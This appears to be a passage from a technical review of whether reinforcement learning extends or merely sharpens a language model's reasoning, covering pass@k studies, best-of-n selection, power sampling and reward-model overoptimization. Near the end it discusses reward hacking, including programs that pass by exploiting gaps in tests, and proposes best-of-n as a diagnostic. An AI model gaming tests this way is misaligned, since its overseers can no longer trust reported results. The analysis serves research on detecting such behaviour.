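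Yang and colleagues also grouped the questions that the starting models had failed by how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples. RL fixed about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6% to 13% of those with none. Fixing a question with none counts as expansion if expansion is defined with a budget of 128 attempts. But a right answer that never appears in 128 samples could still have a probability of up to about 2.3% per sample (the 95% upper limit).

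Such rare answers also mattered during training. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain on average. An RL run draws many more samples than an evaluator usually does, and it can reinforce a correct answer when one appears. If the baseline has too few attempts, RL will seem to have created behaviour that it only made more frequent.

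Verma ran a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems, again comparing Qwen3-14B with the checkpoint at RL step 200. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop from 20 problems solved to 19. The ten problems that the starting model never solved also remained unsolved after RL, so Verma cancelled a longer run.

Verma acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that the result applies to one training recipe. If RL had made one in four unsolved problems solvable, it would still have failed on all ten in this test by chance about 6% of the time. This run also raised pass@1, the model's success rate on a single attempt, only slightly.

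### The invisible leash

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why RL should stay close to the base model. RL can't reinforce an output that the model never samples. They define a model's support as the set of correct outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Their theorem is that the RL model's support lies inside the base model's.

Applied strictly, the theorem rules out nothing for real language models. The softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible output is in the support. Wu and colleagues recognise this and replace zero with a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. An output with a probability far below the threshold will probably not appear during training, so expansion is unlikely, but not impossible, within a given number of rollouts.

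They also derive an upper bound on the probability that one update can give to an output below the threshold. Without any added exploration, the bound is

$$e^{\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

where τ is the threshold and δ is a limit on the KL divergence from the base model. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once δ reaches 0.5 nats. For an output of 5,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token is enough to reach that. Many RL recipes, including the one in Yue and colleagues' controlled experiment, have no KL penalty at all.

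The argument also treats each output separately, but a model can learn parts of a solution from different problems. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, and the base model gets each right in 1% of attempts. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises its success rate to 50%, the model will produce the whole solution in about a quarter of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for the tasks on which ProRL gained coverage, though they did not test it.

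Their measurements support the leash better than the theorem does. They compared RL models with their starting models on mathematics, and most of them also on programming, science and factual questions. The first three comparisons in the table used 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each problem in the other subjects. The next two used half as many, and the last used 256 on mathematics alone.

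| RL model | Solved by both | Only by the starting model | Only by the RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 2,400 | 163 | 36 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 761 | 104 | 83 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but both are small next to the number of problems that the two models share. ProRL's split is far too uneven to be chance, but the differences for Phi-4 and OLMo are not convincing by themselves. If RL had no net effect and each problem in the last two columns were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time for Phi-4 and about one time in seven for OLMo.

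A few tasks showed the opposite, but for one of them, colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the conclusion depends heavily on how many attempts the starting model gets. ProRL solved 88% of these with one attempt, while its starting model solved none with one attempt, 19% with 64 and 90% with 4,096. What looks like a large expansion at 64 attempts therefore looks like mostly sharpening at 4,096.

The answer can also depend on which checkpoint researchers test. Wu and colleagues followed a 300-step run from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the checkpoint at step 30 had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained five and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% before training to 79.7%. On two other tests, some intermediate checkpoints had more gains than losses, but the final one had a net loss.

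### Which models and runs the evidence covers

Almost all of this evidence comes from openly released models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%, but their repeated-sampling comparisons cover only the smaller models. The controlled runs lasted a few hundred steps, and most tasks had short answers that a program could check. Many of the starting models had also learned from a stronger model's reasoning before RL. Wide coverage in such a model may come from that earlier training, so it does not show what a plain base model could do.

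Large production runs differ in ways that could change the result in either direction. More steps could reduce coverage further, as they did in Yue and colleagues' run and in the DAPO run. A wider range of tasks could reduce overfitting, and tools could give the model information it would never have produced by sampling. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL at larger scale would eventually surpass the base model. Outside researchers usually can't check, because developers of the largest models rarely release the checkpoint RL started from.

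## When does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Several studies find that the RL model keeps or extends its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts they allow. Most of these studies differ from the experiments that support sharpening, for example in how they define success, how long they train or what kind of task they use.

### Counting only sound reasoning

A base model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and a thousand attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and estimate it in the same way as pass@k.

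The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

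The other tests showed less benefit from RL. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model needed only a few attempts to produce a sound solution, which left little room for improvement. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems all had whole-number answers, while Minerva includes many physics questions with free-form answers. The 2026 conference version by Wen and colleagues extends the claim to programming.

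The result's reliability depends on the judge, which accepted a solution only if its reasoning was complete as well as accurate. It may therefore have rejected brief base-model solutions that were right but skipped steps. Such errors hurt the base model more. If the judge rejects half of all valid solutions, a model with one valid solution to a problem loses credit half the time, and a model with ten loses it about one time in a thousand. Wen and colleagues took several verdicts on each attempt and checked some of the hardest by hand. This reduces random errors but would not remove a consistent preference for solutions written out in full.

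They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let *p* be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. In a large GRPO group with reward standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

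With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, rollouts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of +1.46, and the others get −0.36. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever α is greater than β. But this argument supports sharpening, because a model that never reasons correctly about a problem has no correct reasoning to reinforce. The evidence for expansion is the measured gap at 1,024 attempts, which comes mainly from one pair of models and two sets of 30 problems.

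### Longer training

Another explanation for the negative results is that the RL runs were too short. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggested that earlier experiments had trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model explored much. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss of coverage. AceReason-Nemotron reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which guessing rarely works.

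But in Wu and colleagues' tests, both model families lost more problems than they gained, and losses also grew during the team's own 300-step run. So longer training is not enough to produce expansion. It may still be necessary in some cases, since Du and colleagues found that improvements in reasoning build up more slowly than changes in format, and a short run could end before they become visible.

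### Models with a known pretraining history

Outside researchers don't know exactly what data Qwen or Llama models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning added a skill or the base model already had it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems. A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

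Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer matched the graph. This measure is as strict as Wen and colleagues', but a program checks the attempts, so no judge's preferences can affect the result.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Training on the 11–14 range, which Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence", raised pass@128 on both of these harder ranges, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

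A second experiment tested how much pretraining exposure RL needs to transfer reasoning to a new setting. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second setting with different objects and wording. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, the RL model could solve even 20-operation problems there. Its correct solutions to harder problems also resembled those from the first setting less, so the model was probably not just rewording old solutions.

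The team also compared RL with midtraining, here next-token prediction on solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, at equal compute. Using most of the compute for midtraining and a little for RL gave the best pass@1 within that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of it for RL worked better, and midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. RL therefore seems to add something on the hardest problems that imitating solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations does not.

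This is the clearest evidence for expansion, because the experimenters chose the base model's training data. The main limitation is that the models are tiny and were trained on only one family of problems. Sampling 128 attempts also can't rule out success rates of up to about 2%.

### Skills learned separately

Another objection is that a longer chain of the same few arithmetic operations is hardly a new skill. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and tests a combination of two different skills, recalling facts from training and reading new facts in the prompt. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model must recall who the partner is. All the people are invented, so ordinary pretraining could not have supplied the answers.

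The researchers used SFT to prepare two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One learned the two skills separately, and the other practised the combined questions directly. The table shows their accuracy on combined questions before RL.

| SFT before RL | Familiar patterns | New combinations of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
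| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Both versions then received the same RL training on combined questions. RL gave the model that had learned the skills separately a large lead over its pre-RL version, and the lead remained at 512 attempts on all three kinds of test. The other model performed the same before and after RL by 32 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the two skills generalised poorly after RL. The same RL algorithm and data therefore produced either expansion or sharpening, depending on the starting model.

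The errors of the model with separate skills suggest that RL made it much better at using the prompt and moving on to what it remembered. Before RL, 86% of its errors involved facts in the prompt, and the first error came on average 18.5% of the way through the reasoning. After RL, 70% involved remembered facts, and the first error came 71.8% of the way through.

However, the model may already have been close to this ability. It answered a quarter to a third of the combined questions before RL, and training with either SFT or RL on as few as 50 of them improved it significantly. A few worked examples in the prompt might have had a similar effect. If so, much of the gap at 512 attempts would come from the model not knowing what the questions required. A control in the same study gives some evidence against this. When both methods used the same 12,800 combined questions, further SFT did best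 on familiar patterns, but RL scored more than twice as high as SFT on relations absent from the training questions.

### Agents that search for information

Tools could make expansion easier, because an agent can use them to get information that its weights don't contain. Zhai and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. In independent retrieval, the agent can plan both searches from the question alone. In sequential retrieval, it needs the first result to know what to search for next. Mathematics without the tool served as a control, since the RL run did not train on it. The table shows how many of 100 problems each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt with the tool could take up to five rounds.

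| Task | Base agent | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent retrieval | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Sequential retrieval | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on sequential retrieval, while SFT on the same 200 training problems reduced it. After SFT, the agent could solve three of these problems that it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve seven others.

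The numbers are too small to support the first half of that conclusion. If RL had no net effect, the six changed problems would still split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Six problems also changed in the mathematics control, where the researchers expected no effect. Pooling the two retrieval tasks gives ten gains and two losses, which would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the two tasks have identical counts, which undermines the claim that expansion is specific to sequential tasks.

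The losses from SFT could also be due to chance, which alone would produce a split of three to seven, or a more uneven one, about a third of the time. The direct comparison between the two trained agents is stronger evidence. On sequential retrieval, RL solved nine problems that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that RL did not. Chance would produce such a split only about 2% of the time. This calculation accounts for randomness in the choice of problems and in sampling, but each method had only one training run, so a different random seed might change the result.

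Two further findings weaken the case for expansion. The RL agent did slightly worse than the base agent with a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, although the reward measures single-attempt success. It also produced more varied searches, with 45.5 different search sequences per problem in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the base agent and 14.7 after SFT. More variety alone could add a few successes. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift of probability among strategies the base agent already had, which is sharpening. Running the base agent a thousand times on the five gained problems would be a much better test.

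*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports larger effects in a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. One version learned to search 26.8 million short biomedical texts and write reports. A grader scored each report by the share of key facts it contained, and the average score rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds of RL. The better of two reports from the final model scored higher than the best of 16 from the base model.

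This is a considerable improvement, but the test has only 65 questions. Because it gives partial credit, a higher best score can come from fuller reports on questions that the base model could already partly answer. Sixteen attempts is also very few, since base models in the mathematics studies often caught up only after hundreds.

The same problem affects the second piece of evidence in *KARL*, which comes from a version trained to find entities that match several clues. After RL, the model solved 37.2% of the training prompts that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, counting a prompt as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The developers had left these prompts out of the RL data, so the model had not memorised them. But the base model might also have solved some of them in another 16 attempts. If its success rate on each prompt were 2.9%, it would be expected to solve about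 the same share without RL. The right control is therefore to sample the base model again.

The base model also often used up its limit of 200 steps on this task, so some of its failures may reflect inefficient searching. When the agent's history grows too long, it summarises the history and continues from the summary, and much of the improvement came from better summaries. The base model scored 0.44 with its own summaries and 0.54 with the RL model's. The RL model scored 0.57 with its own summaries but only 0.46 with the base model's. RL improved a skill that long searches depend on, but the base model's success rate with more steps and many more attempts is unknown.

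### Reinforcement learning with hints

GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by adding solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem, chose 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved, and fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

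Across five models and three mathematics tests, the full recipe raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The improvement was especially clear for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where pass@256 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the full recipe and fell to 55.4% with plain RL.

The teacher's solutions brought in information from outside the model, so these gains are not evidence that RL alone expands coverage. The paper compares only the base model, plain RL and the full recipe. Separating the effects of RL, the hints and the choice of problems would take one arm with the hints but no RL, and another with the same choice of problems but no hints.

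Some of the baselines are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. A tight length limit or a failure to extract its answers could explain these scores. The teacher's solutions had to end with a boxed answer, so part of the gain may come from teaching the models to finish in the required format.

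### The base model barrier

These experiments suggest that RL needs some initial success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how much it needs in a simplified setting. A response consists of *N* tokens, each chosen from *k* possibilities, and every prompt has exactly one correct response. They train only the model's last layer and assume that some choice of weights for that layer scores every correct token above the alternatives by at least a margin γ.

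Suppose that the reward is 1 for a completely correct response and 0 for anything else, and that the base model produces the correct response with probability α. The number of reward queries, or responses that the checker has to score, needed to bring the error on such prompts down to ε is then at most about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. A prompt that the base model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts therefore adds a term of about 1,000, which is affordable.

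To reduce the error over all prompts, the model also has to learn the ones it is weakest on. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile as the base model's probability of success at a given point in the ranking of prompts from hardest to easiest. For an error of 1%, the value at the 1st percentile replaces α in the formula. If the base model does no better there than picking tokens at random, 1/α becomes *k*^N. With ten possible tokens (*k*) and 20 positions (N), that is 10²⁰ queries.

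They also prove that, in the worst case, no learning algorithm can avoid this if it has only the base model and rewards for complete responses. Pretraining the base model to do better than random guessing on those prompts can, in the worst case, take about as many labelled examples as reaching the target error by pretraining alone.

Rewards for individual steps remove the barrier. If a checker can approve each token as the model writes it, the model can find the right one at each position before going on. The worst-case term falls from *k*^N to about *Nk*, or from 10²⁰ to 200 in the example. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding a reward for correct steps also helped, though much less, raising pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

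The barrier theorem is less relevant to real training than its exponential numbers suggest, because real problems usually have many correct solutions and RL normally changes more than the last layer. As a worst-case result, it also proves only that some sets of problems are this hard. It doesn't cover cases in which a model learns steps on easier problems that harder ones also require, which seems to be how the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments went beyond their base models.

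### When both sets of results can be true

The two sets of results are compatible because they mostly concern different combinations of base model, training problems and test problems. If pretraining has prepared the base model well for the test problems, it will solve most of them given enough attempts, so RL can raise coverage only slightly. This fits Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests and Zhang and colleagues' problems with 2 to 10 operations. If the base model almost never solves the training problems, it gets too little reward to learn anything from RL.

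Expansion is most likely between these extremes. The base model needs to have the component skills and occasionally solve some of the training problems, and the test problems need to require new or longer combinations of those skills. RL can then expand the set of problems the model solves by sharpening its component skills. As each skill becomes more reliable, the model can start to solve problems it used to fail almost every time.

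The sampling budget also matters, because an RL model's lead over 64 base-model attempts can disappear when the base model gets 4,096. The evidence that RL can take a model beyond its base model's abilities is best for small models on artificial tasks, where researchers controlled what the model had learned before RL. For larger models on realistic tasks, the evidence still depends on an imperfect judge of reasoning or on small numbers of attempts.

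## How much can be had by selecting among the base model's own outputs?

A base model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will usually give a wrong answer unless something picks out the correct attempt. Best-of-n samples n outputs and keeps the one a scorer rates highest, so it selects for reward without changing any weights. If best-of-n performs as well as an RL checkpoint, selection among the base model's own outputs is enough to explain the checkpoint's result.

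### Which scorer to use

On Wang and colleagues' training problem, which has a faulty answer key, best-of-16 would return the key's answer about two thirds of the time if it selected by the training reward, and almost always the right answer if it selected by correctness. A learned reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer, might score either answer higher.

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers should select among the base model's outputs by the training reward, because the RL run was exposed to the same scoring mistakes. Selecting by the true answer gives pass@n, the highest success rate any scorer could achieve. Learned reward models are mainly useful for tasks that no program can check, such as writing a helpful reply.

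### What ideal RL would do

Many RL recipes maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the model could represent any distribution over outputs *y*, the best solution for a prompt would be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *r* is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted distribution. Wu and colleagues' idealised update is the pass/fail case, with 1/β in place of their β. Two outputs with the same reward keep their relative frequency, and an output with zero probability stays at zero, so ideal RL reweights the base model's outputs and adds none.

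With a pass/fail reward, best-of-*n* does the same thing on any single prompt. It makes correct outputs more common as a group, but leaves the relative frequencies within the correct and wrong groups unchanged. Each *n* therefore corresponds to some β, but the matching β differs from prompt to prompt. The table uses a β of about 0.27, which multiplies the odds of success by 39.6, as best-of-16 does when the base success rate is 0.1.

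| Base success rate | Best-of-16 | Ideal RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.975 |

Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most *n*, because it draws only *n* samples. It therefore tends to understate how much RL can increase rare behaviour.

When rewards are graded rather than pass/fail, the best-of-n and tilted distributions are close but not identical. Assuming evenly spread rewards, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, came within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) analyses the gap between ordinary best-of-n and the tilted distribution as outputs grow longer.

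### How far selection moves the distribution

Suppose again that the base model succeeds with probability 0.1 and the scorer is a pass/fail checker. All 16 attempts fail with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 0.185, so best-of-16 succeeds with probability 0.815. Papers usually calculate its KL divergence from the base model as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.84 nats. But the actual divergence is smaller:

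$$0.815 \log\frac{0.815}{0.1} + 0.185 \log\frac{0.185}{0.9} \approx 1.42$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the usual formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is exact only in the limit where every output gets a different score and no output is likely to appear twice. A scorer that gives every output a different score could rank all correct outputs above all wrong ones and would also reach a success rate of 0.815. But it would also rank outputs within each group, and this extra reordering accounts for the remaining 0.42 nats. A pass/fail checker avoids the extra reordering because it leaves ties within each group, which best-of-n breaks at random.

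The gap widens as *n* grows, because selection by this checker can move the distribution by at most log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, which is the result of keeping only successes. At *n* = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats. Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes no ties, but Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, point out that later work by Youssef Mroueh removed this assumption. The bound therefore also holds for pass/fail rewards, though it can be very loose.

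### Selection without a checker

A model's own probabilities can also serve as the score. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution *p*:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

They mostly used α = 4, at which an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

This method, power sampling, sharpens the distribution over complete answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose that one opening word leads to a single complete answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4² and 0.6², and picks the first 31% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², and picks the first 57% of the time. It therefore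 favours openings that lead to one probable answer over those that lead to many less probable ones.

The sum in the formula runs over every possible output, so nobody can compute it for long texts. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and replaces the old text *y* with the new text *y′* with probability

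$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

Here *q*(*y′* | *y*) is the probability of proposing *y′* when the current text is *y*. Including it corrects for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. The uncomputable sum cancels out. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. With enough attempts, the texts would follow the power distribution exactly.

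Karan and Du compared this with GRPO trained on MATH problems. They tested both on MATH500, the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
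| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 25.2 of the 28.9 points that GRPO added to the mathematics model, and 20.8 of the 24.2 it added to the general model. Lowering the temperature alone recovers 19.4 and 13.0 points respectively, so a large part of the gain requires only a change to a sampling setting. The base score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also low compared with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

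Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO runs had trained only on mathematics. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is poor evidence for power sampling because GRPO made that model worse at programming. Its HumanEval score was 21.3% before GRPO and 13.4% after, compared with 73.2% with power sampling.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the RL model's for every *k* above 1, and matched the base model's at large *k*. However, it uses about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on every question. RL takes a lot of compute for training, but sampling from the trained model then takes about as much as sampling from any other.

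Sharpening the base model's distribution improves accuracy only if its more probable outputs also tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that the power distribution is the tilted distribution whose reward is the model's own log-probability, with α = 1 + 1/β. They also prove that, as α increases, accuracy on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and this log-probability, so sharpening lowers accuracy on prompts where the model tends to give wrong answers higher probability.

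A simpler selection rule did even better in their tests. They drew four outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.25 and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This scored 75.6% on MATH500, compared with 71.4% for single outputs from power sampling, and needed about half as many tokens.

### Likelihood against correctness

These results might suggest that the reward contributes little beyond making the model more confident. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by running the same RL procedure with different objectives. One run rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded outputs that were probable under the starting model. Other runs trained the model to imitate the power distribution at various values of α, either with no reward or in combination with the reward for correctness.

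Mittal and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models for 500 steps and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000. The table shows single-attempt accuracy. The RL rows are for the final checkpoint unless labelled otherwise. HMMT and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% | 9.4% |
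| Power sampling, α = 4 | 46.3% | 65.8% | 27.6% | 6.9% |
| RL for probable outputs, best checkpoint | 40.9% | 63.5% | 35.4% | 13.6% |
| RL for probable outputs | 1.9% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| RL towards the power distribution, α = 1.25 | 38.5% | 61.7% | 35.2% | 15.3% |
| RL for correct answers | 51.5% | 66.9% | 40.9% | 16.6% |

The reward for correctness gave the best result in every column, and training with it was stable. Rewarding probable outputs improved results at first, but the models later collapsed. Every additional token lowers an output's total probability, so the most probable outputs are very short. When Mittal and colleagues calculated the reward over a fixed number of tokens instead, the final scores on MATH-500 rose from 1.9% to 44.5% for Llama and from 19.6% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5. The collapse therefore came mostly from the effect of length, and is weak evidence about whether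 the models' confident answers are right.

Mild sharpening did better than the paper's conclusions suggest. Training Qwen3-4B towards the power distribution with α = 1.25 raised its HMMT score by 5.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the correctness reward, and achieved half of the correctness reward's gain on AIME 2024. The same method barely improved Llama.

The poor results for power sampling on the competitions are less reliable. At α = 1, power sampling should be equivalent to ordinary sampling, but it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5% for ordinary sampling. The two 3-billion-parameter models show similar losses on MATH-500, which Mittal and colleagues do not explain. Something in the sampler seems to reduce accuracy regardless of α. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 5.2 points higher at α = 4 than at α = 1.

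The experiment shows that likelihood is a worse scorer than correctness, but not that RL goes beyond what the starting model can produce. A reward for correctness can also work by making the starting model's correct outputs more frequent, even those that were improbable. Using the true answer to select among 16 outputs from Qwen3-4B before the experiment's RL training would solve 45.6% of the AIME 2024 problems and 21.1% of the HMMT problems, both higher than the RL model's single-attempt accuracy. All three starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over to base models.

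### When the scorer makes mistakes

Selection by a learned reward model can go too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in the place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then selected or trained against the small models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

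$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a' - b' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and scored each output by the lowest score from five reward models. For best-of-n, this prevented the decline up to the largest *n* tested, 12,500. For RL, preventing the decline also required a small KL penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites other evidence that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it.

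The true reward does not always fall as *n* grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, it rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. In some of their tests with small reward models, not selecting at all worked best. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n can be optimal for win rate (how often its output beats a competing one) if *n* is well chosen, but remains open to reward hacking, in which poor outputs get high scores. The paper's remedy is to penalise outputs that are improbable under the original model.

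Selection works differently with a pass/fail checker, which doesn't rank the outputs that pass. Suppose that 8% of a base model's programs solve a task and another 2% pass only by exploiting a gap in the tests. Best-of-16 returns a real solution 65% of the time and an exploit 16% of the time. The ratio of solutions to exploits is four to one for any *n*, and ideal RL would preserve it too.

Best-of-n is therefore a useful check for reward hacking. If most of an RL checkpoint's passing programs on that task are exploits, selection among the base model's outputs for the task can't explain that. The model may have learned the exploit on other tasks, or RL may have reinforced it by chance early in training and then built on it.

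### Matching on KL divergence

Researchers often compare RL and best-of-n at the same KL divergence, assuming that both have then moved equally far from the base model. This can show which method gets more reward for a given amount of change. If the base model solves a prompt 10% of the time, a model that solves it 81.5% of the time must have a KL divergence of at least 1.42 nats from the base model on that prompt. Best-of-16 with a pass/fail checker achieves this success rate at exactly that minimum. If an RL checkpoint with the same success rate is 20 nats away, the other 18.6 nats come from changes that the success rate did not require, such as longer solutions or a preference for one correct method over another.

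KL divergence can't show whether those changes matter, or whether two methods have optimised equally hard. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, since some changes raise the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. They found that RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and also reached a far higher divergence before the score began to fall.

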